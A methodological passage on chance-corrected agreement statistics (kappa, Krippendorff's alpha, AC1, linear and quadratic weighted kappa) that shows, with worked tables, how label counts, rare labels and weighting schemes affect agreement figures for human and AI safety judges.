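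Concentration has another effect when the extra labels are rarely correct and rarely chosen. The experiment with known reliability from the previous section, reported in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), tested this by having more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. Raters had two, four, six or eight options, but only the two longest bars were close enough to confuse. Even with eight options, raters chose the short bars in only 5.5% of decisions. In the table below, true reliability is observed agreement minus the matches that came from guessing, which the researchers could estimate because they knew the correct answers.

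| Options | Observed agreement | Kappa | S | True reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Adding options barely changed kappa, because the raters still mostly used two labels. S rose by 0.24 even though the raters barely improved. So before attributing a higher kappa to a longer label set, an analyst should check that raters used the extra labels.

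The accuracy implied by S varied much less than S did. The formula gives an accuracy of 82% for an S of 0.40 with two options, and 83% for an S of 0.64 with eight. A larger k raises S but lowers the accuracy that a given S implies, and the two effects nearly cancel.

### Errors that both raters make

An implied accuracy can be wrong even when it is steady. With two options, the implied accuracy in the bar experiment was 82%, but the published averages show that the raters were about 77% accurate. Zhao and colleagues counted 16.4% of pairs as chance agreement, which they define as twice the share of pairs in which both raters were wrong. Both raters were therefore wrong in 8.2% of pairs and right in 61.9%. They disagreed in the other 29.9%, where exactly one of them was right, so their accuracy was 61.9% plus half of 29.9%, or about 77%.

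The bars varied in difficulty, which would explain the gap. The two longest bars differed by eight pixels in the easiest sessions and by one in the hardest, and the same kind of calculation gives an accuracy of roughly 91% for the easiest and 57% for the hardest. Two people who never communicate will still both do badly on the hard items, so their errors coincide more often than independence predicts, and the formula counts some of that overlap as skill.

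With two equally common labels and equally accurate raters, the effect has a simple form. If ρ is the correlation between the raters' errors and c is their corrected accuracy,

kappa = c² + ρ(1 − c²)

In the bar experiment, ρ is about 0.16. If raters are 85% accurate, a correlation of 0.3 would raise kappa from 0.49 to 0.64, and the formula would then overestimate their accuracy as 90%.

Suppose both raters know the answers to the same items and guess independently on the rest. Kappa is then c instead of c², and each rater's accuracy equals their observed agreement. A kappa of 0.49 would imply 74.5% accuracy with two labels instead of 85%, and 54% with ten labels instead of 73%. Even these figures are too high if the raters share a false belief, because they will then agree on wrong answers more often than they would by guessing.

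Bakeman assumes that real observers must be at least as accurate as the simulated ones. That assumption can fail when raters share errors, so it is safer to read an implied accuracy as the accuracy the raters would have if their errors were unrelated. A comparison between tasks can also mislead if raters share more errors on one task than on the other, for instance because the two AI judges on one task come from the same developer.

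*Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (2024) builds correlated decisions into the agreement coefficient for yes/no labels. It assumes that each rater is either certain or uncertain about an item. When uncertain raters agree, it counts part of that agreement as true agreement, based on the correlation between their decisions. This may suit a study of whether raters think alike, but it doesn't help someone checking accuracy, because the correlation may come from shared mistakes.

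Adding a third rater helps more. According to *Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, error rates can't be estimated from two fallible observers alone. With two labels, two raters' results provide three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the true share of unsafe items, and each rater's error rates on safe and on unsafe items. Three raters provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. The calculation still requires errors to be independent once the true label is given, so a third rater that makes the same mistakes as the first two won't solve this.

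### Accuracy that falls as distinctions become finer

The table at the start of this section assumes 85% accuracy for any number of labels. In practice, more labels often require finer distinctions, and raters make more errors. Raters who are 85% accurate with two labels have a kappa of 0.49. To match that kappa, they need to be 80% accurate with three labels, 76% with five and 73% with ten. Kappa rises only if accuracy stays above these levels.

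In the Arabic benchmark *SalamahBench*, two annotators had a kappa of 0.71 with two safety labels, which implies an accuracy of 92%. At that accuracy, three labels should have raised kappa to about 0.78, but it fell to 0.60, which implies an accuracy of 85%. The 85% is rough because the annotators used the three labels unevenly, and a calculation from S gives 88%. Either way, the number of labels alone can't explain the fall, because in the fallible-rater model more labels raise kappa at a given accuracy. A more likely explanation is that the three-way distinction was harder to draw.

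*A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) reprints results from a larger example in forensic science, in which firearms examiners judged whether bullets came from the same gun. The examiners could answer identification, elimination, unsuitable for comparison, or one of three grades of inconclusive. The organisers later sent them some of the same bullets again without telling them. For bullets from different guns, examiners repeated their earlier answer in 64.7% of 1,855 comparisons. Counting the three inconclusive grades as one label raises this to 83.6%.

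Kappa, calculated from the same table, is 0.51 with all six labels and 0.66 with four. More than half of the changed answers went from one grade of inconclusive to another, so the two additional labels mostly added a distinction that examiners could not draw consistently. Examiners were repeating their own judgments and probably repeated some of their errors, so the kappas are weak evidence about accuracy. But they show that finer labels can lower agreement by more than the chance correction raises it.

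The effect of adding a label depends strongly on which label is added. Suppose two raters sort replies into safe and unsafe, which are equally common, with 85% accuracy and independent errors. Their kappa is 0.49. If the sample also contains blank replies, which make up a third of the enlarged set, and both raters always recognise them, a "blank" label raises observed agreement from 0.75 to 0.83 and kappa to 0.75, although the raters are no better at telling safe from unsafe. If the team instead splits "unsafe" in the original sample into two equally common kinds that the raters can't tell apart, they detect unsafe replies as well as before but have to guess the kind. Observed agreement then falls to 0.56 and kappa to 0.29.

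## Checking whether a rare label drives the figure

Counting the labels on a form can mislead when raters rarely use some of them. Suppose raters put 70% of replies under one of twelve hazards and spread the rest evenly over the other eleven. Two raters guessing at those rates would match about half the time, just as they would with two equally common labels. Kappa and alpha depend on how evenly raters use the labels.

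The effective number of labels measures this unevenness. With mⱼ again as label j's average share across the raters, it is

1/Σ mⱼ²

The effective number of labels equals k when raters use all k labels equally, and falls towards 1 as they use one label for nearly every item. It is 2.0 for the twelve hazards and 3.3 for the neurologists' four diagnoses. When *SalamahBench*'s annotators went from two safety labels to three, it rose only from about 2.0 to 2.2.

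Scott's pi uses Σ mⱼ² as its chance agreement, so it equals S with k replaced by the effective number. The effective number is therefore the number of equally common labels that pi corrects for, and roughly the number that kappa and alpha correct for.

### Equally accurate raters, fewer unsafe replies

If two raters are each right on 85% of replies and err independently, as in the fallible-rater model, their kappa is 0.49 when half the replies are unsafe. If only 10% are unsafe, each rater correctly flags 8.5% of all replies and wrongly flags another 13.5% (15% of the safe ones), so each flags 22% and passes 78%.

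The raters are as accurate as before, so A stays at 0.745. But E rises to 0.22² + 0.78² = 0.657, and kappa falls to 0.26. The two labels are now equivalent to 1/0.657, or about 1.5, equally common labels. AC1 rises to 0.61 because its chance agreement shrinks as the labels become more uneven.

| Truly unsafe | A | E for kappa | Effective number of labels | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.745 | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
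| 30% | 0.745 | 0.539 | 1.85 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.745 | 0.657 | 1.52 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.745 | 0.698 | 1.43 | 0.15 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 0.745 | 0.735 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 0.65 |

*Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of lecture notes, derives the general formula. If p is the true share of unsafe replies and a is each rater's accuracy,

kappa = p(1 − p)/(p(1 − p) + a(1 − a)/(2a − 1)²)

Kappa is highest when p is 0.5 and falls as either label becomes rare, unless the raters are perfect or guessing. A rare label can change kappa more than the number of labels does. In the same model, going from two equally common labels to ten raises kappa by 0.20, while going from 50% unsafe replies to 10% lowers it by 0.23.

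The raters are as skilled as before, but their flags are less reliable because unsafe replies are rarer. When half of all replies are unsafe, 85% of the replies one rater flags are unsafe, and 75% are also flagged by the other rater. When 10% of all replies are unsafe, these figures fall to 39% and 42%.

### Six judges, six questions, six languages

The six-judge safety study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues contains some extreme cases. The researchers took 50 requests asking an AI model for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as whether someone qualifies for a credit card, from the public safety benchmark AIRBench-2024. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each with different names, places and currencies, for a total of 300. Another 39 requests concerned overt harms such as violence, self-harm and crime. The model often refused to vary these, so the researchers wrote variants by hand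 and ended up with 56.

GPT-4o-mini also answered every request, and Google Translate turned the requests and answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The judges were GPT-4o-mini itself, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Their six questions covered refusal, safety and whether each answer was helpful, explained itself, gave enough warnings and handled cultural cues properly.

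The study had no reference labels. It measured whether a judge gave the same verdicts on all six language versions of an answer, whether it did so on ten reworded versions of each advice answer, and whether different judges agreed on the same text. These are some of the results for single judges across languages:

| Judge and question | Requests | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A: safe? | Advice | 98.67% | 0.09 |
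| Gemini: safe? | Overt harm | 94.67% | 0.80 |
| Command A: refused? | Advice | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemini: refused? | Advice | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini: safe? | Advice | 100% | undefined |
| Gemma: helpful? | Overt harm | 100% | 1.00 |

Counting the rare answers explains the first two rows. Command A's figures imply that it gave its rarer verdict, presumably "unsafe", about 13 times in 1,800. When it gave that verdict in one language, it gave the same verdict in another only about 10% of the time. Gemini gave its rarer verdict for about 16% of answers and repeated it in another language about 83% of the time.

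A single odd answer among 1,800 would produce exactly the figures published in the third row. Alpha is always zero when one label differs from all the others, however many items there are. Gemini's 0.86 fits a similar pattern, with one stray "refused" plus one reply that it labelled a refusal in all six languages. If that is how the labels fell, a single reply accounts for the whole difference between 0.00 and 0.86.

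The last two rows show perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini gave every advice answer the same safety verdict, so A and E are both 1 and the formula becomes 0/0. Gemma used both "yes" and "no" and repeated every verdict, so its alpha is 1.

Rewording the advice answers gave similar contrasts. On safety, Haiku had raw agreement of 84.8% and an alpha of 0.65, while GPT-4o-mini had 98.9% and 0.13. GPT-4o-mini therefore ranks above Haiku by raw agreement but below it by alpha.

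Low alphas between judges sometimes had other causes. On the safety of advice, the six judges' alpha was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language, with raw agreement of 74–79%. Much of this came from Haiku, which called most of the advice unsafe because it thought AI models shouldn't give such advice. It matched the other judges only 45% of the time on average. That is a dispute about what "safe" means, and rarity has little to do with it. For overt harm, alpha was 0.42–0.61 on safety and 0.89–0.93 on refusal. (The French and Farsi figures for advice are identical throughout, probably through a copying slip, but leaving one out doesn't change these ranges.)

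The researchers also compared some English and Hindi verdicts by hand. In one case, an answer predicted a named person's credit score without a disclaimer. Gemini called the English version safe but called the Hindi translation unsafe because the disclaimer was missing. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict, so the rare label marked a real problem that Gemini had missed in English.

### Distortion or missing evidence

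Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes of kappa in 1990. Kappa can be low despite high observed agreement if both raters use one label for most items. At the same observed agreement, kappa can also be higher when the raters differ in how often they use each label than when they are similar.

Both appear in a small example. A person flags 20 of 100 replies as unsafe, and three judges each agree with the person on 80 replies. The first two judges are adapted from artificial tables in *Measurement in Health and Disease*.

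| Judge | Replies flagged | Flagged by the person too | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Flags as often as the person | 20 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Flags twice as often | 40 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

Critics of kappa think it corrects too much for chance when labels are skewed. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed AC1 as a more stable alternative. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (2013), which Gwet co-wrote, chance agreement shouldn't exceed 0.5, but kappa's estimate of it, E, can approach 1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) notes that AC1's estimate can't exceed 0.5.

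This argument has some merit. For Command A's safety verdicts, E is about 0.985, and it would be odd to conclude that the judge guessed on 98.5% of answers. In a similar example from Quarfoot and Levine, three people estimate the experience of seven airline pilots. Twenty of the team's 21 ratings are identical and the other is one step higher, yet the usual coefficients rank this team below one that disagreed about every pilot.

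Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to safety labels in *DistressBench*, a benchmark that tests how chatbots respond to people in suicidal crisis. Three clinicians made 2,908 judgements of whether a reply met a criterion. On criteria asking for a disclaimer, such as a statement that the chatbot isn't a clinician, the clinicians agreed 92.8% of the time. Only 5% of those criteria were met, so kappa was 0.27, while AC1 was 0.92. Rein and colleagues call AC1 "the more faithful summary" and argue that kappa falls towards zero when labels are this skewed, however well raters agree.

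With a 5% base rate and 7.2% disagreement, a second clinician confirmed a "met" verdict only about 28% of the time. The high raw agreement comes almost entirely from replies that both clinicians thought had no disclaimer. Skew makes kappa very sensitive to a few errors on the rare label, but it doesn't necessarily make kappa low. Gemini's refusal verdicts were far more skewed and reached an alpha of 0.86.

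In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three language models decide whether medical chatbots' answers suggested lab tests or a specialist. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.6% of answers with a kappa of 0.000, while OLMo and Qwen agreed on 96.2% with a kappa of 0.375. Liu and colleagues conclude from the low kappas that the models don't agree on which answers are the rare positive ones. On another question, whether the answer suggested managing symptoms at home, Llama and OLMo agreed only 31.1% of the time, and kappa was again 0.000. One would expect a kappa of zero whenever a rater gives nearly every item the same label, whether or not that label is usually right.

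AC1 doesn't settle the dispute. In the example with three judges, it is highest for the judge that never flags anything and lowest for the one that catches every reply the person flagged. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several kappas did, which is an advantage with small samples. But it also reports Vach and Gerke's objection that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the original estimate. For the same reason, verbal bands designed for kappa, such as "substantial", shouldn't be applied to AC1.

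Vishnubhotla and colleagues use both interpretations. They warn in their methods that skew may deflate alpha and kappa, and later describe high raw agreement with near-zero alpha as agreement "without meaningful reliability". Both are right, but about different questions. Low kappa on a skewed task is good evidence that one rater's rare label doesn't tell you much about the other's, but as the 85% example shows, it is poor evidence that the raters are less skilled than on a balanced task. When the rare label occurs only once or twice, neither a high nor a low value deserves much weight.

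### Does kappa handle imbalance robustly?

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges on replies to users with psychosis. They expected mostly "no" verdicts and chose kappa over the F1 score, a common measure of classification accuracy, because kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner".

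In one study, researchers adapted 16 messages from published clinical cases and collected replies from four models, 64 in all. Two people answered seven yes/no questions about each reply, such as whether it validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. The two people's answers had a kappa of 0.80, and they settled their differences by discussion. Among the model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 against this consensus, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. The judges' majority vote had a kappa of 0.74.

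The range was much wider for individual questions, with kappas from 0.34 to 1.00 for single judges and from 0.34 to 0.97 for the majority vote. Agreement was highest on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help. For the majority vote, it was lowest on whether the reply embellished or expanded on the delusion.

Kappa is robust to imbalance in one useful sense, because a judge that always answers "no" gets zero however rare "yes" is. But kappas from questions with different base rates aren't directly comparable. Suppose the consensus is correct and a judge is right on 90% of replies with the problem and 90% of those without it. Its expected kappa is 0.80 if 32 of the 64 replies have the problem, 0.58 if six do and 0.33 if two do. Differences in base rates alone could therefore lower kappa almost to the lowest value in the study.

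Reese and colleagues suggest that the question about embellishing was harder because it is more abstract. They may well be right, but checking this requires the number of "yes" verdicts for each question. The paper doesn't give those numbers, although its data are public. The perfect score on professional help needs the same check. Skew can't have caused it, but it would mean much less if only a few replies had failed to suggest help.

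The overall kappas have a different problem if they pool all 448 verdicts, as they appear to. If "yes" is correct for 5% of one set of verdicts and 90% of another equally long set, two raters who guess at random at those rates would have a kappa of zero on each set. Their pooled kappa would be 0.72, because they get credit for knowing that "yes" is rare in one set and common in the other. In *DistressBench*, the clinicians' kappa was 0.64 when pooled and 0.43 when averaged over the seven kinds of criteria. Rein and colleagues report both and acknowledge that pooling inflates the first.

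### Agreement per label, counts and enriched samples

The simplest remedy is to report agreement separately for each label. If two raters use a label f₁ and f₂ times and both use it on b items, agreement on that label is

2b/(f₁ + f₂)

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed these separate figures for yes/no labels in a companion to their paper on the paradoxes. In the example with three judges, agreement on "unsafe" is 0 for the judge that never flags, 0.50 for the one that flags 20 replies and 0.67 for the one that flags 40. Agreement on "safe" is between 0.86 and 0.89 for all three. These figures should also be reported with base rates, because two raters who each flag 20% of replies at random will still match on about 20% of their flags.

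*Whose Safety?* (2026), in which two AI models classified research papers, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label. For one group, in which every paper had the same label by design, it lists kappa as undefined and gives the other two figures. That is better than entering a 0 or a 1, which readers could mistake for a finding.

The number of rare cases should appear as well. In *DistressBench*, the clinicians judged about 300 replies, so if each reply had roughly one disclaimer criterion, only about 15 were met. Confidence intervals help too. *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an approximate standard error for kappa over N items:

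√(A(1 − A)/(N(1 − E)²))

With 300 replies and two raters who are 85% accurate, the 95% interval is 0.39 to 0.59 if half the replies are unsafe and 0.11 to 0.40 if 10% are. The approximation used for these intervals isn't reliable when the rare label occurs only a few times.

A team can deliberately include more rare cases in the sample. This gives better evidence about whether raters recognise unsafe replies, but it also raises kappa. The two raters in the worked example would have a kappa of 0.49 on a test set that is half unsafe and 0.26 on live traffic that is 10% unsafe. Their agreement on the unsafe label would also fall, from 0.75 to 0.42. A comparison between tasks should therefore use samples with similar shares of unsafe items, or at least state the shares.

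A team that knows how it drew its sample can use weights to estimate the figures for live traffic. Suppose a filter marks 1,000 of 10,000 replies as suspicious, and the team labels 150 of those and 150 of the rest. Each labeled reply stands for about 6.7 replies if it was marked and 60 if it wasn't. Adding up these weights, rather than counting each labeled reply once, gives an estimate of the agreement table for all 10,000. The estimate may be rough, because a single disagreement on an unmarked reply counts nine times as much as one on a marked reply.

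The added cases also need to be as difficult as those the judge will see in use. Blatantly dangerous replies are easy to collect, but raters agree on them more readily. This complicates comparing Command A's alpha of 0.09 with Gemini's 0.80, because the requests about overt harm gave the judge more unsafe answers and probably made them easier to recognise.

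## Weighting disagreements on an ordered scale

Cohen's kappa counts a disagreement between severity scores of 4 and 5 the same as one between 1 and 5, even though only the second means that one rater would ignore the reply and the other would escalate it. According to *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data*, this can "dramatically understate" how well raters agree on ordered labels. Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968 to account for how far apart two labels are.

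### Penalties that grow with distance

Weighted kappa assigns a penalty to every pair of labels, with no penalty for a match. It compares the penalties the raters incurred with those expected by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement)/(expected weighted disagreement) = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ/Σ wᵢⱼpᵢqⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the penalty for labels i and j, and aᵢⱼ is the share of items that the first rater labels i and the second labels j. As before, pᵢ and qⱼ are the raters' base rates. Linear weights set the penalty to the distance between the labels, |i − j|, and quadratic weights set it to the squared distance, (i − j)². A penalty of 1 for every disagreement gives ordinary kappa, and with two labels all three versions are the same.

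Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change kappa, so only the ratios between penalties matter. On a five-point scale, linear weights penalize confusing 1 with 5 four times as heavily as confusing 4 with 5, and quadratic weights penalize it sixteen times as heavily. Many papers list credits instead of penalties, which gives the same kappa. On the same scale, a match gets a credit of 1, and a one-point disagreement gets 0.75 with linear weights and 0.94 with quadratic weights.

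Warrens (2012), in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*, gives a small table that is easy to work through by hand. Warrens calls the labels A, B and C, but they could be three grades of severity:

| | Second: mild | Second: moderate | Second: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First: mild** | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| **First: moderate** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| **First: severe** | 0 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
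| **Total** | 8 | 5 | 12 | 25 |

The raters match on 12 items, differ by one step on 12 and differ by two steps on one. The number expected by chance in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 25. For the two corner cells where the raters are two steps apart, that gives (9 × 12 + 9 × 8)/25 = 7.2 items. The same calculation gives 9.2 items one step apart. The three coefficients are then

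unweighted: 1 − (12 + 1)/(9.2 + 7.2) = 0.21

linear: 1 − (12 + 2 × 1)/(9.2 + 2 × 7.2) = 0.41

quadratic: 1 − (12 + 4 × 1)/(9.2 + 4 × 7.2) = 0.58

These raters had more one-step disagreements than chance would produce, but far fewer two-step disagreements. The more a two-step disagreement costs, the more credit they get for avoiding it. (Readers who check the original should know that the figures it gives as weighted disagreements, such as 0.84 and 0.62, are actually weighted agreements. The kappas are correct.)

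### Interval and ordinal distances in alpha

Krippendorff's alpha can also weight disagreements, using one of several definitions of distance. With interval distances, the penalty is the squared difference between two scores, as in quadratic kappa. For the 25 items above, interval alpha and quadratic kappa both round to 0.58.

Ordinal distances depend on how often the raters used the labels. To find the distance between two labels, add up the number of times all raters used each label in between, plus half the uses of the two labels themselves. The penalty is the square of that sum. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example in which four observers use five labels 9, 13, 10, 5 and 3 times. The distance from the first label to the third is

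9/2 + 13 + 10/2 = 22.5

so the penalty is 22.5², or about 506. If the observers had used the second label only three times, the distance would have been 12.5 and the penalty about 156. A label that nobody uses adds nothing to an ordinal distance, whereas an interval distance still counts it as a full step. On the same data, alpha is 0.74 if the labels are treated as unordered, 0.82 with ordinal distances and 0.85 with interval distances.

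Ordinal weighting can produce odd results on a severity scale. Suppose two raters score 100 replies and together use the scores 1 to 5 a total of 120, 40, 20, 12 and 8 times. The ordinal distance is 80 from 1 to 2, 56 from 2 to 5, and only 10 from 4 to 5. Because these distances are squared, confusing 1 with 2 counts about twice as much as confusing 2 with 5, and 64 times as much as confusing 4 with 5. This makes sense if the scores are only ranks, because moving a reply from 1 to 2 moves it past many other replies, but it makes little sense if a 5 means a threat to someone's life.

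Ordinal alpha is also awkward for comparing tasks because the same one-point disagreement gets a different penalty when raters use the scale differently. Interval distances avoid this by assuming that every step on the scale is the same size. Linear and quadratic weights make the same assumption.

### When agreement on the middle label counts for nothing

Quadratic weights have a peculiarity that Warrens demonstrates with three tables. The first is

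| | Second: mild | Second: moderate | Second: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First: mild** | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 |
| **First: moderate** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **First: severe** | 1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| **Total** | 12 | 9 | 8 | 29 |

The other two tables are identical except that they add 21 or 71 items that both raters call moderate.

| Items both call moderate | All items | Observed agreement | Unweighted kappa | Linear kappa | Quadratic kappa |
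|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 50 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 71 | 100 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Observed agreement nearly doubles, and quadratic kappa doesn't move. To see why, number the labels −1, 0 and 1, and write u for the first rater's score and v for the second's. The penalty for an item is (u − v)², which equals u² + v² − 2uv. The total penalty the raters incur is 22 in every table, because the added items contain no disagreement. Over N items, the total expected by chance is

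Σu² + Σv² − 2(Σu)(Σv)/N

The first rater chose mild and severe 12 times each, so Σu is 0 and the last term disappears. The remaining terms add up to the number of times the two raters together chose an end label, which is 24 + 20 = 44. An item that both raters call moderate has u = v = 0 and adds nothing to that number either. Quadratic kappa is therefore 1 − 22/44 = 0.50, however many such items there are.

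Linear weights count a two-step disagreement twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and quadratic weights count it four times as much. Going from 29 items to 100 raises the expected number of one-step disagreements from 10.9 to 34.4 and lowers the expected number of two-step disagreements from 8.3 to 2.4. With quadratic weights these changes cancel and the expected total stays at 44, but with linear weights it rises from 27.4 to 39.2. The observed linear total stays at 18, so linear kappa goes up.

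Warrens proves the general result for any scale with an odd number of points. The result requires one rater to use the scale symmetrically, with the lowest label as common as the highest, the second lowest as common as the second highest, and so on. In one five-point example, observed agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.55 while quadratic kappa stays at 0.775.

Severity ratings of ordinary traffic are unlikely to meet this condition, since most replies are harmless. Preference tasks come much closer. If researchers randomise which of two replies appears first, raters will prefer the first about as often as the second, and pairs that both raters call a tie will add almost nothing to quadratic kappa.

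Quadratic kappa is zero in two more of Warrens's tables, although the raters match on 3 of 30 items in the first table and on 20 of 30 in the second, including 17 that both place in the middle. Linear kappa is −0.14 for the first table and 0.20 for the second. Warrens concludes that anyone who wants to report a single coefficient for an ordered scale should use linear weights.

### What quadratic kappa measures

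That zero is defensible. In the table with 20 matches, the first rater's labels have the same distribution whether the second rater calls an item mild or severe. The raters agree on many middling items but show no sign of agreeing about which items are mild and which are severe.

*A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2024) recommends linear kappa for studies of agreement (how close raters' scores are on the same items) and quadratic kappa for studies of reliability (how well the scores distinguish between items).

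Quadratic kappa suits reliability because it can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. Warrens credits this result to Fleiss and Cohen (1973) and Schuster (2004). With the labels numbered in order, and with variances and covariance calculated by dividing by the number of items,

quadratic kappa = 2 × covariance/(variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

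For the 25 items, this is 2 × 0.44/(0.72 + 0.774 + 0.026) = 0.58, as before. The formula links quadratic kappa to the methods researchers use for numerical measurements. It also shows that quadratic kappa is lower when one rater is consistently harsher than the other, which doesn't affect an ordinary correlation. If an AI judge scores every reply exactly one point higher than a person does, and each rater's scores have a variance of 1, their correlation is 1 but quadratic kappa is 0.67.

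Quadratic kappa has the same drawback for comparing tasks as ordinary kappa has with rare labels, because its value depends on how varied the items are. Suppose that on each of two tasks, two raters' scores have the same mean and an average squared difference of 0.5. If each rater's scores have a variance of 1 on the first task, quadratic kappa is 0.75. If the variance is 0.4 on the second, perhaps because nearly all its replies are mild, kappa is 0.375, although the raters' scores are just as close.

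For this reason, Vanbelle and colleagues recommend also reporting how often the raters used each label, along with a measure of disagreement in scale points. The simplest is the mean absolute deviation, the average number of points between two raters' scores. In their example, two experts classified 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 and were one step apart on the other ten, so the mean absolute deviation is 10/33, or 0.30. For the same data, unweighted kappa is 0.55, linear kappa 0.66 and quadratic kappa 0.77.

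### Linear kappa as an average of yes/no decisions

In *A note on the linearly weighted kappa coefficient for ordinal scales*, Vanbelle and Albert answered the common objection that weighted kappa's weights are arbitrary, for the case of linear weights, by showing that they are equivalent to splitting the scale in two at every possible point. The linear penalty is the number of splits on which two raters disagree. A five-point scale has four splits: 1 against 2–5, 1–2 against 3–5, 1–3 against 4–5, and 1–4 against 5. Scores of 1 and 5 fall on opposite sides of all four, while scores of 4 and 5 are separated by only one.

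Linear kappa is therefore a weighted average of the ordinary kappas for the splits, where each split's weight is 1 − E. *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas* (Warrens, 2011) illustrates this with two pathologists who graded 118 tissue slides from 1 (negative) to 5 (invasive cancer).

| Split | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Weight (1 − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
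| 1 against 2–5 | 0.924 | 0.652 | 0.781 | 0.348 |
| 1–2 against 3–5 | 0.839 | 0.520 | 0.664 | 0.480 |
| 1–3 against 4–5 | 0.847 | 0.718 | 0.459 | 0.282 |
| 1–4 against 5 | 0.975 | 0.926 | 0.655 | 0.074 |

The weighted average is 0.649, which is the linear kappa for the full table. Kappa is lowest for the split between cancer that has not yet invaded surrounding tissue and cancer that has. One pathologist put 23.7% of the slides in the two invasive grades, and the other put only 8.5% there.

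This is a good argument for linear weights when a scale serves several decisions. A severity score might determine whether a reply is logged, sent to a person for review or blocked, each at a different threshold. But an average can be high even when agreement at one threshold is poor. If a team acts only on scores of 4 and above, the kappa for that split is more relevant than any weighted kappa. The weights in the average also reflect how often raters use each side of a split, not how much the decision matters. In the example, the split for grade 5 has by far the smallest weight because grade 5 is rare.

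### The weighting power as a continuous setting

Linear and quadratic weights are two settings of one quantity, the power γ to which the distance is raised. Van Oest (2022), in *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter*, treats γ as continuous. A power of 1 gives linear weights and 2 gives quadratic weights. A power of 0.5 gives what are called radical weights, and as γ approaches 0 the coefficient approaches its unweighted version. If O(l) is the observed share of items on which the raters are l steps apart and E(l) is the share expected by chance,

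coefficient = 1 − Σ lᵞO(l)/Σ lᵞE(l)

This covers weighted versions of S, Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi and Fleiss' kappa, which differ only in E(l).

The coefficient rises with γ if the ratio O(l)/E(l) falls as the distance grows. For the 25 items, the ratio is 12/9.2 = 1.30 at one step and 1/7.2 = 0.14 at two steps, which explains the increase from 0.21 to 0.58.

Published data usually follow this pattern. Van Oest cites a 2013 comparison by Warrens in which quadratic kappa was higher than linear kappa for 19 of 20 published tables. In van Oest's own collection, the coefficient was rising at γ = 1 in 27 of 31 data sets. When agreement is low, changing the weights can move kappa from below chance level to above it. For a table that Cohen published in 1960, unweighted kappa is −0.09 and quadratic kappa is 0.13.

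A quadratic kappa below the linear one is therefore unusual and worth investigating. It means large disagreements are relatively common, which might happen if one rater treats a set of violent jokes as harmless and the other treats them as serious threats.

Van Oest also provides a way to estimate a version of the coefficient that a paper didn't report. It requires the coefficient's slope and curvature, which are its first and second derivatives with respect to γ. If the power changes by d, then

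new value ≈ reported value + slope × d + ½ × curvature × d²

The slope adds up one term for every pair of distances l and m, with l smaller than m:

ln(m/l) × (share of l) × (share of m) × (O(l)/E(l) − O(m)/E(m))

The "share" of a distance is its fraction of the total expected penalty. The 25 items have only one pair of distances, with shares at γ = 1 of 9.2/23.6 = 0.39 and 14.4/23.6 = 0.61. The slope is 0.693 × 0.39 × 0.61 × (1.30 − 0.14), or about 0.19, and the curvature is about −0.03. Linear kappa is 0.407, so the estimate for quadratic kappa is 0.407 + 0.192 − 0.015 = 0.584, and the true value is 0.579. For unweighted kappa, where d is −1, the estimate is 0.200 and the true value is 0.207.

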